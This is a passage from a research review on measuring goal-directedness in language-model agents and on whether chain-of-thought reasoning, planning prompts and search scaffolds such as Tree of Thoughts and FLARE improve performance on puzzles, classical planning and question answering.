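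The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on two further tests, which measured how readily a model rebuilt a fallen tower of 15 blocks and how many readings it took when asked only to estimate a height. However, the four main tasks share an environment and several subtasks, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. An error in simulating how well a model measures, for example, would distort that model's scores on Information Gathering and the Combined task in the same direction. The team also left out runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare among the larger models, but an agent that never finishes might be one of the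 least goal-directed.

Encouragement made only a limited difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers on Information Gathering when the system prompt told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when the prompt told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its measuring ability allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance when it tested ten prompts on five models of about the same age. Calling a task meaningless or futile reliably reduced the quality and length of the answers, whereas promises of money, threats and appeals to purpose had mixed effects. However, one of the discouraging prompts included the statement that "there is no point in trying hard", which a model could read as an instruction to try less hard and may simply have followed.

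### A scaffold that raises success but not the score

The formula shows how a scaffold could improve an agent's results without making it more goal-directed. In a made-up example, an agent acting at random earns a return of 14. A language-model agent with no scaffold earns 16, and its subtask results imply that it could earn 18. Its goal-directedness score is (16 − 14)/(18 − 14) = 0.5.

Suppose a developer gives the agent a more accurate measuring tool, and the agent's return rises to 17. The experimenter repeats the subtasks with the tool and estimates from the results that the agent could now earn 20. The score is (17 − 14)/(20 − 14) = 0.5, the same as before, because the agent still misses half of the gain it could achieve.

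Suppose the developer instead adds a checklist that reminds the agent to repeat its readings before building. The agent was already careful when measuring was its only task, so the bound stays at 18. The return again rises to 17, so the score rises to (17 − 14)/(18 − 14) = 0.75.

The tool and the checklist both raise the return from 16 to 17, so their effects can't be told apart from the returns alone. If the experimenter didn't repeat the subtasks after adding the tool, the bound would stay at 18, the agent with the tool would also score 0.75, and the tool's accuracy would be mistaken for diligence in the agent. Like maximum entropy goal-directedness, the score also credits the agent with any diligence that the checklist supplies.

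### What the score takes for granted

The bound assumes that a model able to do every part of a task can also put the parts together. If it can't, a low score might reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. However, on every task except Information Gathering, the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

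Experiments on other tasks suggest that combining steps is difficult in itself. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested questions that need one commonsense step and one arithmetic step. On average, models answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly, and most failures came on questions where the same model could do both steps separately. The gap between separate and combined performance was as large for reasoning models as for the others. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4o failed 49% of problems despite being able to solve each step, while the reasoning model o4-mini did so on only 18%. *STaD* (2026) describes models that seem competent at every step in isolation but fail when they have to apply the same knowledge in context. The formula would count all of these failures as a lack of goal-directedness, even if the models were using their abilities as well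 as they could.

Models also reason less about each task when a prompt contains separate tasks that don't need to be combined. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several unrelated ones into a single prompt. With ten hard science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. In the open-weight models whose reasoning they could measure, the reasoning spent on each question typically shrank in proportion to k^−0.54, where k is the number of questions. At k = 10, a question gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The questions that normally needed the longest reasoning were affected most.

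This resembles the drop in measurements per block, but Li and colleagues explain it as a failure to budget reasoning for longer prompts. A model that has learned roughly how long a response should be might reason less about each part of a long task, whatever its goal. The score would reflect unused ability under either explanation, so finding out why the agent isn't using that ability takes a different experiment.

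The method also assumes that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model doesn't make its full effort on the subtasks either, its measured capability will be too low and its score too high. In the made-up example, an agent that earns 16 but could earn 20 should score 0.33. If it makes too little effort on the subtasks and its capability is estimated at 18, it will score 0.5. Everitt and colleagues argue that the drop in performance from subtasks to full tasks supports their assumption. The drop does show that the models tried harder on the subtasks, but they may not have tried as hard as they could. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked only to estimate one block's height and could take as many readings as it liked, it stopped after three. The team also uses the number of readings in this subtask as a separate sign of goal-directedness, so it treats the same behaviour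 as capability in one calculation and as motivation in another.

Finally, the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and repeated measuring conflicts with both. A model that stops early might be pursuing those goals consistently while scoring poorly on the tower task. Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem of how finely to specify a goal therefore remains even after controlling for capability. Here the rival descriptions of the model's goal would be "build the tallest tower" and "build a tall tower without taking too long", and the experimenter could test them by giving an explicit reward for each extra reading.

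### Reasoning models and scaffolded agents

The prompt encouraged all eight models to write out their reasoning before each action, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with and without reasoning. Everitt and colleagues also didn't test any scaffold beyond the basic loop, such as a planner or tree search. They tried reasoning models but left them out because these often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) describes a related tendency in reasoning models of that period to rely on their own simulations over feedback from the environment. The omitted models might well have received low scores, since an agent that makes up a measurement is failing to use a measuring tool it has.

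No published study appears to have computed the score for reasoning models since then, or for the same model with and without a scaffold. Arghal and colleagues discuss the measure but control for ability in a different way. Their maze agent, which runs on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, always reached the goal when it needed the key to get through a door. In the variant without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. An inability to navigate can't explain that detour, but the agent might have failed to notice that the door was missing.

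The score could help to interpret improvements like the one Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. Their agents search a hidden grid for items that they have to collect in a certain order. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% when the scaffold supplied an explicit record of the cells and items found so far. The record contained only information the agent had already seen. If GPT-4.1 can reconstruct it from the history when asked to do only that, the scaffold got the model to use an ability it already had; otherwise, the scaffold supplied a missing ability. Park and colleagues didn't run this test, so either explanation could account for the gain.

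More recent models also misuse noisy measurements, by repeating them either too little or too much. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 measurements each to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins. On the main version of the task, simple scripted strategies used between 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and usually chose a winner it had measured only once, even though it sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used at least 75%, largely because they ran out of new candidates worth trying. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 a list of untried candidates greatly improved their final choices on real protein data. The list did part of the search for them, so it probably raised their capability on the task as well as their performance.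 These results are also evidence against treating the number of measurements alone as a sign of goal-directedness.

Some direct evidence suggests that models can fail to act on what they know. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average payouts. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, they still chose the button that had paid best so far 64% of the time. Further training with reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning narrowed the gap.

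Reasoning may help to close such gaps even without improving what a model knows. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in a maze with a key and a door. They decoded the agent's apparent beliefs about its situation from its internal activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. Similarly, the checklist in the made-up example led the agent to make better use of an ability it already had. But the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also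 fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from a change in how the loss was measured.

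## What written reasoning adds to planning

Premise 1 is that adding reasoning or planning raises success on tasks with many steps. Written reasoning is the easiest addition to test, because an experimenter only has to have a model solve the same problem with and without it.

Written reasoning should help with planning because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Suppose a model has to say where a counter ends up after twelve moves on a board. If it answers at once, it has to work through all twelve moves in one pass through the network. If it writes down the position after each move, it only has to update the previous position, which is already in the text. Writing gives the model more sequential steps of computation and a place to keep the results. It also preserves mistakes, because a model that writes the wrong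 position after move five will start move six from there.

### Gains on mathematics and symbolic tasks

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that eight worked examples were enough for PaLM 540B, a Google model, to set a record on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that developers had fine-tuned for the task and paired with a separate program that checked its answers.

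Later work showed that mathematics benefits unusually from chain of thought. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (ones a program could solve, such as sorting words), by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Even the small gains elsewhere may come partly from extra computation, since the direct answers used less.

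Sprague and colleagues also split the mathematical and logical problems into planning, which meant turning a problem into equations or another formal description, and execution, which meant working out the answer from that description. Chain of thought helped mainly with execution, so much of its benefit on these tasks was more accurate calculation. Handing the model's formal description to a conventional solver worked even better.

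### Classical planning

Planning puzzles are symbolic tasks too, so written reasoning should help with them. In classical planning, a formal description lists the objects, the possible actions, the starting state and the goal. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, for example, the agent moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. A program can check whether a proposed plan works.

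Early language models such as GPT-3 planned very poorly in a study from Arizona State University, which The Next Web reported in *Large language models can't plan*. Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench, which became a common test of planning. Kambhampati argued that plans from a language model need an external check. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) endorses this position for robots, where one wrong action can be dangerous.

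*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) found that chain-of-thought prompting improved Blocksworld results only when the worked examples in the prompt were very specific to the type of problem, and that the improvement faded quickly as the stacks of blocks grew taller than those in the examples. A model that had learned a general procedure from the examples should also have solved problems with a few more blocks.

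The latest reasoning models are much better at planning. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes them as nearly matching classical planners, the specialised search programs for these puzzles, on well-known types of problem. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains from a 2023 competition. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The team also made a version of every task with random strings in place of all the meaningful names.

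| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | Solved with names obscured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |

Gusmão and colleagues object that the models' skill rests on knowledge of the world, because performance collapses when the names are obscured. That is true of GPT-4.1 and partly true of DeepSeek-R1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with obscured names. In its reasoning, it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles in its training data. But it never identified the other four domains, and it solved only seven fewer tasks across them.

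The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, doesn't lead in every domain. In Rovers, a domain about resource management, it solved 16 of the 45 tasks, while LAMA solved 34. The language models also used far more computing power than the planners, which run on a single processor core. Kambhampati's practical advice still holds, because Gemini failed on 115 tasks and a language model, unlike a classical planner, may return a plan that doesn't work.

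Some models also find efficient plans. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 often found the shortest possible plans in complex Blocksworld problems where the classical planner LAMA found longer ones. But LAMA is designed to find any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still perform much better when the task requires a shortest plan.

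It is less certain how much of this progress comes from written reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for problems that require reasoning. This is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't test GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were obscured, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This suggests that the model relies on reasoning when it can't use familiar words as a guide, but it doesn't show how many tasks the model would have solved without reasoning.

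### Two kinds of planning skill

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared the same models with and without written reasoning. They used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions about planning problems and plans, with 130 questions of each of eight kinds.

The maze with the key and the locked door illustrates four of them. An applicability question is about which actions are possible now. A progression question is about what would change if the agent stepped onto the key's square. A reachability question is about whether something could ever become true, such as the agent standing on the goal square while the door is still locked. A landmark question is about what must happen in every solution, such as picking up the key.

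The team tested open-weight models from three families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. In the direct condition, the models answered without reasoning. In the chain-of-thought condition, their thinking mode was on and the worked examples included reasoning. In the scratchpad condition, a model worked inside OpenCode, a scaffold for software agents, and kept files listing the states it still had to explore, the states it had checked, dead ends and possible answers.

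To find out whether the questions measured one ability or several, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Here each model in each condition counts as a separate test-taker. If there is one ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If a question requires two abilities, the probabilities multiply:

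p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a model exceeds the difficulty by 3 on one ability and falls short by 2 on the other. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 0.11. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the two margins would add up and the chance would be σ(3 − 2), or about 0.73.

The version with two abilities that multiply gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. Versions with three or four abilities predicted unseen answers only slightly better. Huang and colleagues call one ability operational reasoning (judging what is possible now and what an action changes) and the other structural enumeration (reachability and landmarks). These labels are an interpretation, and the benchmark's division into eight kinds of question may have helped produce the pattern.

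Chain of thought was associated with an increase of 1.81 in the log-odds of passing the operational reasoning part of a question, which would raise an even chance to 86%. The log-odds for structural enumeration fell by 0.39, which would lower an even chance to 40%. With a scratchpad, the changes were +1.97 and −1.19, which would turn even chances into 88% and 23%. Larger models were also much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration.

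Seven of the eight models that could use the scratchpad properly were no more accurate overall with it than with chain of thought. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, answered 47.8% of 800 questions correctly without reasoning, 62.0% with chain of thought and 53.6% with the scratchpad. On the most structurally difficult quarter of the questions, it got 1.0% right with the scratchpad.

In one earlier agent run, a model was asked to name an action in a delivery problem that could never become possible. A correct answer was to unload a package from the plane at a place with no airport. The model instead named a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. It had inferred from the plane's starting location which places were airports, although the problem listed the airports. Its notes included a reminder to check whether any other location was an airport, but it never checked.

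Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of the facts that could become true. Its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 56.9% with ordinary chain of thought to 70.0%. Filler text made no difference, and a list altered to support the wrong answer lowered accuracy to 22.8 points below the level without a list. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program. So the model could use a list it had trouble producing. But similar help barely changed its accuracy on landmark questions, which was 52.3% with the help and 53.8% without it, so a missing list doesn't explain every structural failure.

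The question format also affected scores. With chain of thought, the models averaged 2.8% when they had to name an action that could never become possible, and 69.0% when they chose from four options. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice version, so the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't come up with.

All of these models are small by current standards, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might have structural abilities that theirs lack. Scores near zero on the hardest questions could also hide modest improvements. The results are compatible with Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at classical planning, both because it is a more advanced model and because a plan needs only one route to the goal, whereas showing that something can never happen means ruling out every route.

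### Losing track of the board

Errors in operational reasoning are easy to see in the 8-puzzle, where a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 board with one blank space until the numbers are in order. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 of these puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, without letting them run code.

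In one attempt, the model made seven legal moves, which left the blank in the centre and tile 1 in the top right corner. It then tried to slide tile 1 into the blank, although only the tiles directly above, below and beside the blank could move. The rest of its solution assumed a board that didn't match the real one. Invalid moves like this were the main reason that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one puzzle.

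GPT-5-Thinking did best. It solved about 8% of the puzzles from plain instructions, 22% after seeing worked examples with reasoning, and 30% after seeing examples that followed a simple search procedure. With up to three further attempts, an explanation of each error, and the length of the shortest solution as a hint, it reached 68%. The successful solutions took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens.

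Schepanowski and Ling then removed the need to work out which moves were legal. At each turn, a program gave the model the current board, its previous move and a list of legal moves to choose from. No model solved any of the puzzles. Every GPT-5-Thinking run ended because the model returned to an earlier position. Schepanowski and Ling see this as a failure of planning, but the set-up may also have made planning harder, because the model had no record of the positions it had visited or of any longer plan it had made. A model writing out a full solution can at least refer back to both.

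Newer models have largely overcome the failure. In October 2026, Cheng and Ling tested seven models on 4-by-4 sliding puzzles, some with blocked squares, in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*. The models had to return the whole solution in one response, with no tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each succeeded on all 1,200 attempts, including puzzles that needed at least 60 moves.

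Smaller or older models still failed often. On puzzles whose shortest solutions were 10 to 40 moves long, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56.0%. In 389 of Haiku's 422 failures, every move was legal but the tiles ended up in the wrong places. A model can lose track of the tiles without attempting an illegal move, so these failures may come from poor tracking as well as poor planning.

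Even the three perfect scorers seldom found the shortest solution, though the prompt asked for it. Astra did so in 26.7% of its attempts on the 10-to-40-move puzzles, and on the longer ones its solutions averaged about 71 moves more than necessary. Every puzzle also had a shortest solution in which each move brought a tile closer to its destination, so none required moving a tile away and bringing it back later. The results show that the best models can keep track of a board over many moves, but not that they can solve puzzles that require such detours. Cheng and Ling also didn't compare the models with and without reasoning, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from written reasoning.

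### When reasoning makes results worse

With the worked examples that helped GPT-5-Thinking on the 8-puzzle, GPT-5-mini scored lower and more often refused to give a solution or asked for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only once, with plain instructions. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro already reason before answering, so the examples may have interfered with their own methods, which worked slightly better.

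Written reasoning also lowered some scores before reasoning models existed. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested chain-of-thought prompts on abstract-pattern puzzles, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-LoRA. The prompts did not improve performance overall. With them, all three models did worse on one set of multiple-choice visual-pattern puzzles converted to text, although GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on some other tests.

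Telling a model what to reason about doesn't reliably help. Huang and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for reasoning about landmarks, reachability and the whole route to the goal. On the structural questions, it did better than the general chain-of-thought prompt for most of the Qwen models but worse for all three Gemma models.

Premise 1 therefore holds for written reasoning on many symbolic tasks, but not for every model, prompt or kind of planning question.

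### What a gain in accuracy says about goals

High accuracy can show that a model's plans depend on the goal in its prompt. Each Blocksworld task specifies its own final arrangement, so a model that ignored the goal would almost never produce a valid plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, and 31 when the names were obscured. A fixed, familiar sequence of moves can't explain those results. The sliding puzzles are weaker evidence because the tiles always have to end up in numerical order, so a model could have learned a routine for that one arrangement. An experimenter could test this by keeping the starting board and asking for a different final arrangement.

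Accuracy is weaker evidence of how the goal affects the choice of actions, which is the subject of premise 2. GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks, 205 and 204. LAMA searches for a route to the goal, and anyone can read its code to see how. GPT-5 might do something similar in its reasoning, or it might apply a learned procedure for each type of puzzle. For example, Corrêa and colleagues found that in Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks. This procedure uses the goal only in the second step.

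A model can also recognize another agent's goal without pursuing one itself. Gusmão and colleagues tested this kind of recognition by showing models some of an agent's actions and asking which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing. GPT-4o's top-ranked answers included the right goal about 44% of the time when it saw a tenth of the actions, and about 45% when it saw all of them. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B improved from 67% to 97%, although it often listed several goals as equally likely when it had seen few actions. Reasoning may have helped it combine the evidence, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

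*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures a model's results relative to its abilities. Chain of thought may raise both equally, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean greater goal-directedness by this measure. Astra's long solutions are also ambiguous, because it may have been unable to find shorter ones or may have stopped at the first one that worked. Asking it to shorten its own solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

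Most of these tests also end when the model has written its answer. A model can write a perfect plan for the maze without ever having to respond to a door that fails to open. A score for the written plan therefore doesn't show whether the model would look for another way to the goal, carry on with the plan or stop.

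## What planning modules and search add to an agent

Unlike a model that only has to write out the solution to a puzzle, an agent has to act and then deal with what happens. Developers add planners, reflection and search to help with this, but these usually come with other help. A ReAct agent may also get a search tool, a reflecting agent gets another try, and a tree search uses many more tokens on each decision. To test premise 1 for planning, we need to know how much of the gain remains after accounting for this other help.

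### The early gains

In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested the ReAct loop with PaLM 540B on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The agent completed 71% of the tasks with its best prompt. The fairest comparison is with an agent that had the same actions but wrote no thoughts, which completed 45% with its best prompt. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained to imitate demonstrations, completed 37%. ReAct's results also depended on which worked examples the prompt contained, and its average across six prompts was only 57%.

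Thoughts helped much less on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The ReAct agent got 27.4% exactly right, and the version without thoughts got 25.7%. Chain of thought, which had no access to Wikipedia, got 29.4%.

Reflexion gives an agent more attempts, which could raise its success rate even if the lessons it writes after failures were useless. Shinn and colleagues controlled for this by letting a ReAct agent retry after each failure without writing lessons. That agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The reflecting agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than the ReAct agent's. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, reflection raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%, but on MBPP, a similar set, GPT-4 did slightly better without it. In the HotpotQA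 tests, the agent found out after each attempt whether its answer was correct, which is possible only when someone already knows the answer.

The gain from Tree of Thoughts was larger. On 100 puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain of thought and 74% with the search. Repeated attempts account for some of this gain, since GPT-4 solved 49% when it sampled 100 chains of thought per puzzle and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. The search used more computation than the 100 chains, at about $0.74 per puzzle compared with $0.47, but it also solved more puzzles.

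### Thirty-two combinations of components

These experiments each tested one or two additions. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each was either included in the prompt or left out, giving 32 versions of the agent, from a bare model to one with all five. The main experiment ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions. The score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

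Liu then calculated each component's Shapley value, the average change in score from adding that component, across every possible order of adding the five. The five values add up to the difference in score between the full agent and the bare one.

Tools had a value of +0.177 and structured reasoning +0.028. Reflection added almost nothing (+0.004), memory lowered the score slightly (−0.016) and planning lowered it more (−0.029). Planning reduced the score in 15 of the 16 combinations it could be added to. The bare model's score fell from 0.047 to 0.010, and the score of the agent with tools fell from 0.284 to 0.204. Planning hardly affected an agent that already had the other four components, whose score went from 0.213 to 0.210.

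The Shapley values were calculated from runs with a single random seed, which overstated the performance of the agent that had only tools. Liu repeated 16 of the combinations with ten seeds and ran all 32 once on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

| Components in the prompt | Llama 8B, mean of ten seeds | Llama 70B, one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tools, planning | 0.222 | 0.399 |
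| Tools, reflection | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection, planning | 0.170 | 0.434 |
| All five | 0.177 | 0.372 |

The small model clearly did worse with the full set than with tools alone. How much planning hurt depended on what else was in the prompt. Adding it to tools lowered the score by 0.011, which could easily be chance, but adding it to tools, reasoning and reflection lowered the score by 0.050. Reflection hurt the small model but helped the larger one, which also did somewhat better when planning was added to tools. Across all combinations, though, planning still had a negative Shapley value for the larger model, about −0.023. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, scored almost the same with tools alone (0.396) as with the full set (0.398).

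The best combination also depended on the task. On the GSM8K math word problems, the 8B model did best with tools, reasoning and reflection, getting 43% right, compared with 24% with all five components and 22% with tools alone. Planning again had a negative value, −0.057.

In this study, however, "planning" was a short instruction to consider, before each action, what information the model still needed, how to find it most efficiently and how the facts so far fitted together. No separate planner wrote a plan, and no program stored or enforced one. A run had at most four steps, so a plan had little time to help. The model could write no more than 256 tokens per step, so planning may have left less room for the action itself. The scores don't show whether the agents carried out the plans they wrote.

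Several other details make the exact numbers less reliable. The tool instructions included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without tools had no proper way to finish, which accounts for part of the +0.177. Only the 8B model's HotpotQA results come from ten seeds. In a preliminary test of planning with tools, reordering the prompt blocks changed the score by as much as 62%, far more than planning did. When Liu replaced components with meaningless text of the same length, scores fell to about 0.03, roughly the level of agents without tools. This shows that the instructions matter, but not whether an extra instruction hurts because of its content or because it makes the prompt longer. Adding meaningless text to the prompt of an agent that kept its tools would test that better.

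Liu's results are good evidence that telling a small model to plan doesn't reliably help on short tasks. They are much weaker evidence about systems in which a program maintains a plan or compares possible futures.

### Greedy choice and lookahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that an agent needs such a program, because reasoning one step at a time isn't planning. In their model of an agent, reasoning gives each available action a score û(s, a) for how good action a looks in state s. The agent then takes the action with the highest score:

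π(s) = argmax over a of û(s, a).

They call such a policy greedy. It can go wrong within two steps. Suppose an agent has to find the country where a film's director was born. It starts at the film's entry in a knowledge graph, a network of entries connected by labelled links, and follows links from there. One link, "filmed in", leads directly to a country, which looks promising because the question asks for a country. Another, "directed by", leads to a person. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it ends at the right country and 0 otherwise.

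| First move | Local score | Reward for first move | Best reward for second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "filmed in" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "directed by" | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy agent follows "filmed in" and reaches a dead end. An agent that looks ahead considers the second move before making the first. From the director's entry it can follow "born in" and earn 1, so it gives "directed by" a value of 0 + 1 = 1. It gives "filmed in" a value of 0 + 0 = 0. The agent therefore correctly chooses "directed by", although neither first move earns anything immediately.

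Wang and colleagues prove three propositions about this kind of situation:

1. Whenever a local score ranks one action above another, there is an environment of two or more steps in which the greedy agent earns 0 and the best policy earns at least M, for any M we like. In the film example M is 1, but it could as well be a million.
2. Beam search, which keeps the B routes with the highest accumulated scores, doesn't remove the problem. If the film also has a "set in" link with a score of 0.8, a beam of two keeps "filmed in" and "set in" and discards "directed by" before seeing where it leads. A wider beam would keep it, but for any fixed width there is an environment with enough tempting wrong moves to crowd out the right one.
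3. In some environments, all policies that use only local scores earn nothing, while a small amount of lookahead earns the maximum. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, although the calculation includes the rewards of two moves, as in the table.

They also show that looking a fixed distance ahead can fail if the reward lies further away. With k steps of lookahead in a task of H steps, and single-step rewards no larger than R, the loss can be at least

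R · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 13-step task could miss three full rewards.

The proofs are sound but narrow in scope. Each one relies on an environment in which the wrong move has the highest local score. But the definition of a greedy policy allows the score to reflect what happens later. If û(s, a) equals the best total reward available after taking action a, "directed by" scores 1, "filmed in" scores 0, and the greedy choice is optimal. So the propositions show that local scores fail when they carry no information about the future. They can't settle whether a language model's reasoning produces such scores, because they are about invented environments, not language models.

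### Whether a chain of thought can look ahead

A chain of thought can avoid the trap. Before choosing a link, the model can write that the country of filming isn't the one the question asks for, and that it needs to find the director first and then the director's birthplace. It may still choose whichever action seems best at that point, but because it has simulated both moves in text, its judgement takes the second into account.

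Some models don't do this reliably. Schmied and colleagues' Gemma 2 models often chose greedily even when their written reasoning was correct. But the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B always reached the goal in Arghal and colleagues' maze when it needed the key to get there, although fetching the key can mean walking away from the goal. A policy that scored moves by their distance from the goal would have failed. The model may have simulated the route or learned that keys come before doors, but either way its choices took account of more than the next cell.

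Wang and colleagues' own classification allows for reasoning that isn't purely greedy. They credit an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting with partial lookahead and partial passing back of values. That agent completed 77.4% of ALFWorld tasks, and their best search-based agent completed 77.8%. The comparison is loose because training gave the first agent different weights from the model behind the second. Still, the small gap suggests that reasoning is not always greedy in the damaging sense.

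The difference between a learned score and a simulation matters for goal-directedness as well as performance. In normal conditions, agents using either one answer correctly. But suppose an experimenter moves the birthplace from the director's entry to a biography linked from the film. An agent that looks ahead will change its first move at once, because "directed by" no longer leads to a reward. An agent with a fixed score of 0.9 for "directed by" will keep following it, much as a rat acting from habit keeps pressing the lever.

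### What FLARE gained

To test their argument, Wang and colleagues built FLARE, a program that searches through possible futures before each move. A language model proposes up to eight actions, and the program simulates 16 routes of up to three moves. To decide which branch to explore next, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) ).

Q is the average result of routes that began with that action in that state, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the action there, and c is 1.4. The second term favours actions the program has rarely tried. Suppose it has visited a state 12 times. An action with an average of 0.6 after eight tries gets 0.6 + 0.74 = 1.34, and an action with an average of 0.5 after one try gets 0.5 + 1.56 = 2.06, so the program tries the second action next.

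A language model judges each simulated route as a whole, and the program uses that judgement to update its estimate of every move on the route. The agent then makes only the first move of the best route and searches again from its new position, so it can revise a plan that rested on a mistaken judgement.

The main tests used three sets of knowledge-graph questions, four models and two existing agent frameworks. Accuracy, averaged over the models and frameworks, was as follows.

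| Questions | Greedy choice | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

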